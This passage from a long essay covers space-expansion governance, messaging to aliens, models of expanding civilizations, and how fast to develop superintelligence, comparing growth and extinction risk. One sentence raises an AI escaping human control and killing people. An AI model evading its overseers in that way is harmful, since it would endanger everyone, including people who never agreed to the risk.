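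Others doubt that waiting lowers the risk. This objection is more serious, because the same calculation also works in reverse. If another century with everyone around one star raises the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss from that added risk is 50,000 times the loss from the galaxies that move out of reach. The lost galaxies therefore barely matter to the decision, which depends almost entirely on whether the delay makes disaster more or less likely. That depends on what people do with the time, which no calculation about cosmic expansion can tell us.

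Whether delay helps also depends on who waits. 80,000 Hours warns that a serious delay may need more international agreement than anyone can get, because expansion offers commercial and military rewards. A partial delay could be worse than none, because expansion would begin with the values and precautions of whoever refused to wait.

### Does distance make the partition real?

Defenders of a plain partition have a reply to much of this. If defense beats attack in space, owners don't need a common government to keep them from conquering each other. And the expansion of the universe will eventually carry the galaxies so far apart that nothing one owner does can reach another.

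There is a reasonable argument that defense is strong. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed system, because the defenders could destroy its resources rather than hand them over. But this threat deters only invaders who want resources, not those who want to kill the inhabitants. Strong defense also would not prevent the race to claim systems, which takes place before anyone has a claim to defend, or stop a bubble of vacuum decay.

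Distance protects better against disasters that spread. In the standard model of cosmology, the distances between far-apart galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. After about 150 billion years, according to Ord, light will no longer be able to cross from one group of galaxies to the next. He calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. In the era of isolation, a disaster in one group can't spread to the others, and each outpost may have more freedom in how it runs itself. Isolation sets in gradually. On Ord's figures, a colony founded 60 billion years from now could affect only the roughly half a million galaxies that today lie within about half a billion light-years of it.

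Gravity holds galaxies in the same group together, so they never separate, and civilizations in them would always share one another's risks. The Milky Way's group has 55 galaxies, and large clusters have about a thousand. Civilizations would also have to survive a very long wait by other means before distance could protect them. For even odds that no one in a single galaxy of 100 billion settled systems triggers a universal disaster in 150 billion years, the risk per system per century would have to be around one in 200 quintillion.

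Separation also comes too late to undo the race, which will be over by then, and it permanently prevents each group from helping those who suffer in the others. It still has some value, because far more lives may be lived after separation than before it. Dangerous experiments and strict rules against them might therefore both be limited to a small early part of history.

The separation may also never happen, depending on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. The standard model has w = −1. If w stays above −1/3 in the long run, expansion stops accelerating, and there is no limit to how many galaxies a traveler, or a disaster, can eventually reach. Recent maps of the expansion by the DESI survey, combined with other data, favor a w that changes over time. According to *Does Early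 Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?* (2026), the acceleration could weaken and eventually stop if the trend continues. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) reports that the strength of the evidence varies with the method of analysis and is not yet decisive. If the acceleration does end, fewer galaxies will move out of reach while a civilization waits, and a partition will be less secure because the owners will stay in contact.

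### Go freely, wait, go with rules, or stay

Free expansion has real benefits. Earth will probably become uninhabitable within about a billion years, while stars elsewhere can support life for tens of thousands of times longer. Settlements around many stars would survive local catastrophes, support far more people, and try out ways of life that no single government would allow. Supporters of free expansion can also argue that an authority able to stop every launch would itself be terrifying, and that a bad one might never lose power. This is their best argument, and the arithmetic above is no reply to it. But free expansion lets one party decide for all the others, including those who wanted to wait.

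Even competitive parties may want some delay. In two of the cases Hanson analyzed, colonists who care only about staying at the frontier still don't leave until growth at home has begun to slow. Sandberg similarly concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stops improving, because over a billion light-years, a gain in speed of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's wait. But the weaker party then loses the race outright, and has the most to gain from slipping away early. A moratorium, meaning an agreed ban until a decision or a date, would above all have to keep that party from leaving.

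A compromise is to let people leave once every probe carries rules against racing, universal disasters and extreme suffering, perhaps enforced by the nightwatchman AI. Owners would keep control over nearly everything else. This also requires some delay, because the rules must be ready before the first departure. Later corrections could travel no faster than light and would have to catch up with the frontier. The compromise also gives up part of the freedom that attracted people to a partition, and every probe would carry any mistake in the rules.

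In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that humanity should give up settling space for the foreseeable future because colonizing the solar system would make catastrophe more likely. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. Colonies on different worlds would grow apart in culture and eventually in biology. They would have powerful weapons and no common government, and fear of one another could push them toward war or harsh rule at home. Deudney does not object to satellites that monitor the climate or verify arms treaties.

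Deudney's case doesn't rely on exotic physics, so it would hold even if vacuum decay were proved impossible. Critics usually object that keeping everyone on one planet is reckless. Deudney answers that the worst threats come from people, who would take those threats with them. That is plausible for war but less so for an engineered plague, which would have trouble crossing to another planet. His argument is also strongest inside the solar system, where colonies would be close enough to threaten Earth within months or years. It applies less to settlements thousands of light-years away.

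Deudney and the supporters of delay may disagree about whether humanity should ever leave, but they want nearly the same thing for the next few centuries, which is for nobody to leave yet. Unlike a launch, a decision to stay can be reversed later. Staying forever is much harder than delaying, because every party must comply forever. If the chance that somebody evades the ban and launches a probe is one in a thousand per century, a launch becomes more likely than not after about 70,000 years.

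## How to treat other civilizations

Anyone with a large enough radio dish can already decide whether to send a message to other civilizations. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) dates the first deliberate transmission, aimed at Venus, to 1962. In the most famous one, in 1974, astronomers celebrating an upgrade to the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a three-minute coded picture toward a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away.

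Private groups later sent messages too. According to the SETI League, private individuals, not a space agency or government, arranged the two Cosmic Call messages sent from a dish at Evpatoria, Ukraine, in 1999 and 2003. In 2013 a company called Lone Signal used a dish at Jamesburg, California, to send messages to Gliese 526. According to Nautilus, it chose that star because it was one of the closest the dish could target in a catalogue of possibly habitable systems. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) found no significant international consultation behind any attempt up to that time, and there is still no policy that guides or limits such messages.

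### Rules for answering, none for calling

Researchers in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, have rules only for what to do after a detection. The International Academy of Astronautics, a nongovernmental body, adopted the first version in 1989 and replaced the 2010 version in June 2026. In the new version, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), the academy asks scientists who confirm a signal to tell the public and the United Nations promptly. It also asks them not to reply until the UN and other broadly representative bodies have considered whether to answer and what to say. Those consultations still need a procedure, which the academy leaves to a separate agreement. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so the declaration does not restrict them.

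In its press release, *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), the academy called replying a decision for all of humanity and said that more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited over 350 people to comment on one draft and received 30 responses. The drafters also decided against asking institutions to sign. The declaration is therefore a professional norm among people who mostly agree with it already, and it doesn't bind companies or governments.

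This worries Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee. In *Beyond the Beacon* (2026), he points out that large companies have the computing power, the AI and sometimes the receivers to pursue a signal alone, with no duty to disclose what they find. Once astronomers announce a confirmed signal, any well-equipped facility can record it. AI might also decode it wrongly, producing a fluent interpretation based more on its human training data than on the signal. In an exercise called A Sign in Space, volunteers extracted a simulated alien message within days but took another year to decode the picture in it. With a real signal, someone could reply based on a wrong interpretation long before anyone found the right one.

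### The argument over calling first

The SETI Institute, a research organization in California, once rejected a proposal by Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak to beam powerful messages at neighboring stars. According to the SETI League, Vakoch then founded METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) International to send them. In February 2015 a group that included Elon Musk and the science-fiction writer David Brin issued a statement opposing such messages. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reported that the group held that nobody can predict whether aliens would be benign or hostile. They wanted a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sent a message.

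Brin was asking for a temporary halt to messaging, which he compared to the pause that genetic engineers once agreed to while they worked out safe practices. He complained that opponents had portrayed critics of messaging as afraid of an invasion, when none of them had mentioned one. Much of the critics' case is about consent. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) describes messaging as a commons problem, in which a few individuals may decide the course of history for everybody, even if the risk is slight. This problem would remain even if most aliens were friendly.

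Shostak replied that he didn't know what standard such a discussion would use to decide. The Space Review also doubts that a fractious world could reach the consensus the statement asked for. This is a real weakness, because if everyone has to agree first, no message will ever be sent. But it calls for a workable decision rule and doesn't justify leaving the choice to whoever has a transmitter. Defenders of messaging also argue that aliens may be waiting to hear from us, and that if every civilization only listens, nobody will ever hear anything. *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* proposes a new institute and a permanent study group for messaging to deal with such questions, but this would probably leave them to people who already want to send.

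### Is it too late to hide?

Vakoch's best-known argument, which he made to Dorminey in *Hiding From Aliens Is No Longer An Option*, is that an interstellar civilization would very likely have picked up our stray radio signals by now. Brin answers that these signals are far too weak. Shostak grants that at 100 light-years they are between a hundred and a million times too weak for receivers like ours. But he says that our receivers become about a hundred times more sensitive each century, and that any civilization able to threaten us would be centuries ahead.

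Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away a civilization with Earth's own technology could detect various signals:

| Signal from Earth | Maximum distance |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, or a deliberate message of similar power | 12,000 light-years |
| NASA's transmissions to its space probes | 65 light-years |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 light-years |

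The distance at which a receiver can detect a signal grows with the square root of the receiver's sensitivity, so at Shostak's pace it rises tenfold each century. After three centuries of progress, phone networks would be detectable from 4,000 light-years away.

But almost nobody in the galaxy can have detected our radio signals yet, however good their receivers are, because the signals haven't had time to arrive. Marconi made the first radio transmission in 1895, so nothing humans have broadcast has travelled more than about 130 light-years, and fewer than one in a million of the galaxy's stars lie within that distance. Nobody can call the signals back, though, so Vakoch's claim may become true later even if it is wrong now. Earth's atmosphere has also shown signs of life for far longer than people have had radio.

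A deliberate message can't overtake the stray signals that have already left Earth, and planetary radar is already as strong as a message would be. But a radar beam crosses a distant star only by accident, and its 12,000-light-year detection range assumes an hour of observation. A sender can aim a message at one star and repeat it until somebody there is sure they have detected it. Critics can therefore object to messages and still accept radar. This distinction also answers much of the concern in the SETI Institute's *Earth Calling Cosmos* that a ban on strong transmissions would interfere with tracking dangerous comets and talking to future settlements.

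### When expanding civilizations would meet

In the long run, the choice concerns civilizations that spread from galaxy to galaxy. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that such civilizations all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they fill, keep others like us from arising there, and last until another civilization displaces them.

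Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. Suppose life must pass n "hard steps" to reach our level, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing one hard step is roughly proportional to the time available, so the chance of completing all n within time T is roughly proportional to Tⁿ. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times longer has a million times the chance of completing all six. Some stars last about two thousand times longer than the Sun, so most civilizations should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues' explanation for our early arrival is that if expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, anyone who arises in empty space has to arise before then.

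The model needs three numbers. Earth's history suggests that n is between 3 and 12. Humanity's own date, treated as a typical one, gives a rate at which such civilizations appear. Their speed comes from the empty sky. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see enormous altered regions, but fast ones arrive soon after their own light, so few observers get to see them coming. That points to more than half the speed of light. On these estimates, they already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and if our descendants expand too, the two sides could meet in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Two of the simulated cases give a sense of the spread:

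| Speed | n | 1% chance of meeting within | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light | 6 | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| 75% of light | 12 | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If ten billion people divided 30 million galaxies, every 330 people would share one, whereas Ord's count of reachable galaxies would give each person two. The model also suggests that messages to nearby stars reach nobody. Quiet civilizations would have to outnumber expanding ones by more than ten million to one for even one quiet civilization to be active in our galaxy now.

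The main criticism is that there may be no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that complex life couldn't evolve until the environment allowed it, and then did so fairly predictably. They don't claim to have disproved the hard steps, but if they are right, humanity may not be early, which is what the deadline was meant to explain. *Against the Empire* (2008) disputes another assumption, that advanced civilizations tend to become expanding empires. Hanson and colleagues reply that a few expanding civilizations would be enough, since they would end up with most of the space.

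*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-spreading probes using only a launch rate, a speed and a starting date, leaving out the hard steps. If the probes travel at a tenth of light speed, launches from just one galaxy in a million would have filled half the universe by now. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. So either launches are extremely rare or we live in one of the remaining gaps. We can't easily infer which from our own existence, because nobody like us would arise in a filled region. The model also doesn't predict when civilizations would meet, and we can learn little from it about those that stay home.

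Whether hard steps exist therefore affects whom our descendants should expect to meet. If Hanson and colleagues are right, they should expect to meet mostly equals, at a distant border. If Mills and colleagues are right, there may be many civilizations but few that expand, and humans would more often be the stronger side.

### Why owning a galaxy doesn't settle it

*Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) works out where the border would fall if whoever reaches a galaxy first owns all of it. Suppose astronomers see a civilization 3 billion light-years away beginning to expand, and both sides can travel at 90% of light speed. By the time that light reaches Earth, the civilization's frontier has covered 90% of the distance, leaving a gap of 300 million light-years. If humans set out at once, the two sides meet in the middle of that gap, 150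 million light-years from Earth.

Waiting a century would move that border only 45 light-years closer, so a rival this far away is no reason to leave before making the decisions that should come first. Those decisions can't wait until the two civilizations meet, because a report from the border would take 150 million years to reach Earth and instructions would take as long to get back.

The party that owns the last galaxy before the border would therefore act for everyone behind it. Its promise to stop expanding would achieve nothing unless its neighbors, who never agreed to it, stopped too. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations would fight when they meet or keep peaceful borders. Sandberg expects strong defenses, which would favor peace, at least with a side that mainly wants resources.

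Ownership is an even worse guide when somebody already lives in the galaxy. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands outside Europe between themselves without involving the people who lived there. Dividing up galaxies could exclude their inhabitants in the same way. *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* describes a scenario in which primitive civilizations live inside a galaxy that advanced ones "own", which could be our own situation. An ownership agreement among humans can settle which of them gets a galaxy, but it doesn't bind residents who never agreed to it. Whether those residents should count in the decision is a separate question.

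### What the stronger side owes

Silence would avoid doing harm through contact, but it is hard to combine with expansion because rebuilding whole galaxies is visible from far away. Non-interference is easier to combine with expansion. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) suggests that older civilizations might quarantine younger ones and share only limited science with them, for fear of giving them the means to destroy themselves. A single visitor can break a quarantine, so everyone who controls nearby space has to keep it. Kipping cites the objection that a galactic quarantine would need a single culture across the galaxy. This may be less of a problem for probes sent from one planet with the same rules than for civilizations that arose separately.

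A strict quarantine could also be cruel. If an asteroid is heading for an inhabited planet, the civilization enforcing the quarantine could deflect it without being noticed, and there seems to be little reason not to. Teaching the inhabitants to deflect it themselves is riskier. Garrett warns that humans might misread an alien message and act on it, or run instructions they don't understand, and a weaker civilization could make the same mistakes with our messages.

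Trade works best between rough equals. Neighboring civilizations could exchange knowledge by radio and agree on where their border runs and which experiments neither may try. But a civilization that has nothing the stronger side wants can't bargain, and if it signs an agreement out of fear, it has hardly consented. So what the stronger side owes it can't depend on what it could win in a negotiation.

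People who object to being exposed to powerful aliens without their consent can hardly claim the right to do worse to someone weaker. The minimum duty is to leave inhabited worlds to their inhabitants, and humanity would give up very little by doing so. Suppose humans hold 10 million galaxies and one in a million contains another civilization. Leaving each of these civilizations its entire galaxy would mean giving up ten galaxies. This loss would be trivial for humanity as a whole, but anyone who had been allotted one of the ten would lose their whole allotment and have every reason to resist. The parties could avoid this by setting aside replacement galaxies before allotting any.

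It is harder to say how much more a civilization owes to others. Olson shows that older civilizations can block a late starter's expansion in every direction. Even if nobody attacks the latecomer, it loses most of what it could have reached. Leaving it some room seems fair, but reserving an equal share for every possible latecomer might leave little for anyone else. It is also unclear what to do about planets where life is still simple. Settling around them might prevent a civilization that would have arisen in a billion years, and people disagree about whether that wrongs anybody.

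Humanity also has a selfish reason for restraint. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) considers the possibility that aliens who value other civilizations would destroy a rapidly expanding one before it wiped out the rest. The likelihood of this is hard to estimate, but humans would be safer with a record of leaving others alone.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a case in which humans are the newcomers. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. An infinite universe would almost certainly contain some of them, though perhaps none within reach.

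These beings may have norms, as countries have laws of war. The norms could come from direct dealings or from a tendency of advanced minds to converge on similar values. They could also arise between beings who never meet, if each predicts what the others would do and acts on the prediction. Distant beings could then influence us by treating something we care about in their region better or worse, depending on how they expect us to behave in ours.

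Bostrom thinks we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. They might be part of what morality is, and older and wiser minds might know more about right and wrong than we do. Newcomers may also owe some deference, just as a strong passenger in a sleeping compartment shouldn't force the window shut when everyone else wants it open. Bostrom concludes that humans should build any superintelligent AI to be a good cosmic citizen. Cosmic norms might let it use part of its resources as it likes, but humans shouldn't insist on their own rule for weighing claims, whether by person, civilization or energy. On this view, the reachable universe may belong only partly to the people who plan to divide it.

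An obvious objection is that nobody knows what the norms are. A host might want humans to gather resources for common use, or it might want them to stay home. Bostrom suggests keeping options open until we know more, which would be sensible even if there were no host. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) tries to infer the norms from what we see in space. If older civilizations exist and have advanced morally, their apparent failure to colonize everything suggests that we shouldn't either. But we would also see no sign of colonization if there were no older civilizations.

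The host's power also doesn't give it moral authority. An open window is a minor imposition, and Bostrom's example of an immigrant who should obey the law covers only mildly harmful laws. If the host's norms allowed the strong to wipe out the weak, humans might have reason to fear the host but no duty to join in. Bostrom accepts that the host might be divided or even at war with itself, in which case there may be few common norms to respect. And if humans are among the first civilizations, there may be no host nearby yet. Bostrom counts the superintelligences that humans may create as possible members of the host, so how humans treat the first weaker civilization they meet could help set the norms that later civilizations inherit.

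A single party can't be a good cosmic citizen on humanity's behalf, even if it accepts Bostrom's whole argument. Other civilizations would judge humans by the first probe to reach them, which may belong to someone who has never heard of the cosmic host.

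## How fast technology should change

People already live with different amounts of technology. An Amish family can do without a car, and a retired teacher doesn't have to use a chatbot. But they can't choose which inventions exist, and the greatest dangers of a new technology depend on whether anybody has it.

### Why nobody can set their own pace

If a country stops its AI research for ten years, foreign discoveries will still reach it through published papers, new hires and imitation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Chinese developers stay close behind American ones by evading export controls on chips and by "distillation" (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If copying takes a year, a country that does no research of its own is only about a year behind the fastest.

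Rivals also respond to each other. If one party races, a cautious party that protects its share by copying the others has to race too. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI by 2028, and Chinese leaders who read this have a reason to speed up.

An engineered pandemic or an AI that escaped human control could kill people even in countries that had banned the research. The danger depends mostly on how fast the fastest party moves, so the most eager party decides for everyone, as with a reply to an alien signal. A slower party bears the same risk but gets the benefits later. An agreed limit, however, would bind those who wanted to go faster, including people who may die waiting for a cure.

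### What can stay local

Communities can still decide which inventions to use and where to put the machines. In the AI 2040 scenario, governments confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones. *Introducing Plan A* says this would keep huge nano-assembly plants away from people's homes. People who dislike rapid change could live far from the zones and still receive medicines from them.

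But all the countries involved monitor the zones, because the overall speed of change still matters to everyone. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would grow ninefold within a decade, and the United States could crush China. Someone could also turn the technology behind a cancer cure into a weapon. So the growth rate inside a zone can't be a local choice, even if the zone's location can.

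### Jones's model: growth against extinction

Economists have tried to work out the best speed. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his model, each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

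A person gets utility u(c) from consuming c, and death counts as zero. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. Running the AI for another year costs δ × v(c) and gains g, so people should stop when

v(c) = g/δ.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. How fast it rises depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, both of which Jones picked for illustration, people should stop when v reaches 10:

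| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and people should not start at all. Two people who both expect 10% growth could disagree about whether to start because one thinks the risk is a percentage point higher. Even if they agreed on the risk, they could disagree because one has a γ of 1 and the other a γ of 2.

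In a richer version of the model, people decide whether to accept a one-time risk of extinction in exchange for a permanently better economy. With a γ of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how happy more consumption can make them. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

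The model treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a premise that Jones points out is debatable. Many people think extinction is much worse because it also prevents all future generations, so they would accept less risk. Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting while safety research lowers the danger. Houlden added that option in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024) and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, reported that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

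### Bostrom's model: when to have the operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on how long to wait before developing superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The patient will die before long without the operation, but might die at once or live for many more years with it. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now.

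Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years, with accidents causing most of the deaths. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

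This compares launching now with never launching. To find the best date, let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Let p₀ be the risk of disaster if the launch happened today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. (If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.) A launch after t years gives an expected remaining life of

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

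The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the life expectancy afterwards. The best date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. People should wait as long as the gain in safety outweighs the risk of dying in the meantime. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. With an initial risk of 20% it is about eight months, and with 5% there should be no wait.

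Bostrom finds that refinements change these dates without overturning the general result. That is fair when safety work makes decent progress. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, and also assuming that life after a successful launch is twice as good shortens it to 6.7. But without any safety progress, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the same two changes reverse the answer twice. In the basic model, it is best to launch at once despite the 50% risk. Adding the discount rate makes it best never to launch, and adding the better life as well makes it best to launch at once again.

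Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first months after researchers have a system they could launch, because they can then test the real system and use it in their safety research. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing before full use, often for a few months or years. A policy that makes the launch depend on test results would be better still, since any date chosen in advance may turn out to be wrong. This approach assumes that developers can hold back a finished system, which is hard if a competitor is a month behind.

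### Two people and one date

Suppose a 25-year-old can expect to live 60 more years and a 78-year-old can expect to live ten. Both know that a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that each year of safety work lowers that risk by a tenth. Both want only to live as long as possible.

For the younger person, m₀ is 1/60, and Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 12.7 years. For the older person, m₀ is 1/10 and the best wait is about four months. The table below shows each person's chance of living to see a successful launch. The last row is the date a third person would choose, as explained below.

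| Launch after | Risk at launch | 25-year-old's chance | 78-year-old's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| 5 years | 30% | 65% | 43% |
| 12.7 years | 13% | 70% | 24% |
| 38 years | 1% | 53% | 2% |

Moving from the older person's date to the younger one's raises the younger one's chance by 19 percentage points and cuts the older one's by 26. Neither is mistaken, and more research into AI risk wouldn't make them agree. The real gap is probably wider, because the model assumes a constant death rate for each person and so overstates young people's risk of dying while they wait. It gives the 25-year-old a 19% risk of dying within 12.7 years, when the true figure in a rich country is closer to 1 or 2%.

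Health has the same effect as age. A 25-year-old with a disease that leaves ten years to live would choose the 78-year-old's date.

The third person cares only about whether humanity survives, and so mainly about future generations. For this person, m₀ is the annual chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that is 0.1% and m₁ is close to zero, the formula gives a wait of 38 years. By then the 78-year-old would almost certainly be dead, and the launch would be about 99% safe.

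Concern for future people doesn't always favor caution, though. Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero, if AI doesn't extend life, but can raise it if AI does, because all future generations would benefit too. In one of his cases, a society that barely discounts the future should accept a risk of about 90% to halve the death rate. This result looks less alarming if society can wait. Future generations don't care much whether longer lives begin in 2030 or 2070, so someone acting for them can usually wait for a safer launch.

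Wealth also divides people. The next table applies Jones's first model to three people who differ only in how much they consume. All three have a γ of 2 and face an annual risk of 1%.

| Consumption, compared with the average American | Value of a year of life | Years of AI use preferred | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 11.5 | 11% |
| Average | 6 | 4.5 | 4% |
| Double | 13 | 0 | 0% |

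The poorest of the three wants to run the AI for more than a decade, while the richest wants to turn it off now. This comparison also assumes that growth raises everyone's income at the same rate. A poor person who expects the rich to keep the gains has much less reason to take the risk.

These tables are a poor guide to any individual's opinion. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds the case for rushing abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but pointed out that people also love their parents, and that concern for parents favors moving faster. He may be right that these concerns roughly cancel out within families, but nothing similar offsets the wish for the world not to end, which the model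 leaves out.

### The case for going fast

Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as quickly as possible, have a strong case. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, a year's delay would lead to more deaths than any government has caused. The people who would die during a delay are mostly old, sick or poor, while many of the people calling for patience are healthy and comfortable. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, should want a faster pace than the average person does.

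Waiting also carries risks, because wars and pandemics will continue to threaten people in the meantime, and advanced AI might help prevent them. *Introducing Plan A*, which argues for a slowdown, concedes that stopping technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. If earlier generations had blocked every dangerous invention until they were sure it was safe, most people would still be poor.

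Accelerationists can also argue that even a justified pause might go badly, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could. Research could move to less careful countries, or from companies to armies if the pause exempts national security. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. The authority that enforces a pause might become a tyranny. A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it, if the people in charge at each launch date were healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more years.

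The 62 million deaths a year are a reason for speed only if the launch is already fairly safe. They are about 0.75% of the people now alive. Counting only the lives of people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year lowers it by five points, and waiting saves far more lives than are lost. If the risk is 5%, the first year lowers it by only half a point, and the accelerationists are right. Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous the technology is and whether delay makes it safer, and the rest is about whose lives count. Delay is irreversible for a 78-year-old who dies waiting, though cautious people often say that a delay can be reversed and extinction can't.

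### A ceiling that rises

AI 2040 tries to find a speed between these positions. In this scenario by the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments set a joint ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time and rate in both countries. Companies keep training and selling models below the ceiling, in data centers that both governments monitor. In the mid-2030s, development stops at roughly the level of the best human experts, and billions of these AIs work on safety.

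*Introducing Plan A* gives three main reasons not to go more slowly than this:

- *The agreement might collapse.* The nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- *Somebody might cheat.* The scenario assumes that inspectors can find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project with the other 1.5% might reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, after somewhat more than a decade.
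- *Dangerous AI will get cheaper to train.* Once a university's computers are enough, governments could prevent it only with very intrusive controls.

All three are reasons to use the time well and finish within a decade or two. They matter less if the agreement is unlikely to collapse. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. If the annual chance is 1%, it has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, and a much longer wait becomes reasonable.

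Even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. That growth rate addresses the concerns of accelerationists who mainly want growth and new medicines, but not of those who expect to die in 2036.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the American and Chinese governments would agree to a ceiling on AI. Both may fear uncontrolled AI, but Friedman is right that they would still have to settle who keeps the lead, who sets the ceiling and who inspects military sites. A joint ceiling removes most of the American lead, so China might accept it, but Americans who share Anthropic's view might not.

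### A ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a global ban on superintelligence. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows exactly how much progress would produce superintelligence, the treaty would also ban steps toward it.

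It measures those steps by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The member country reports the run to an international agency before it starts |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

By outside estimates, training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as much computing power as the treaty's upper limit, so the treaty would stop the training of most leading models rather than slow it. The limit for further training of an existing model is one-tenth as high. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be moved to monitored sites within 120 days.

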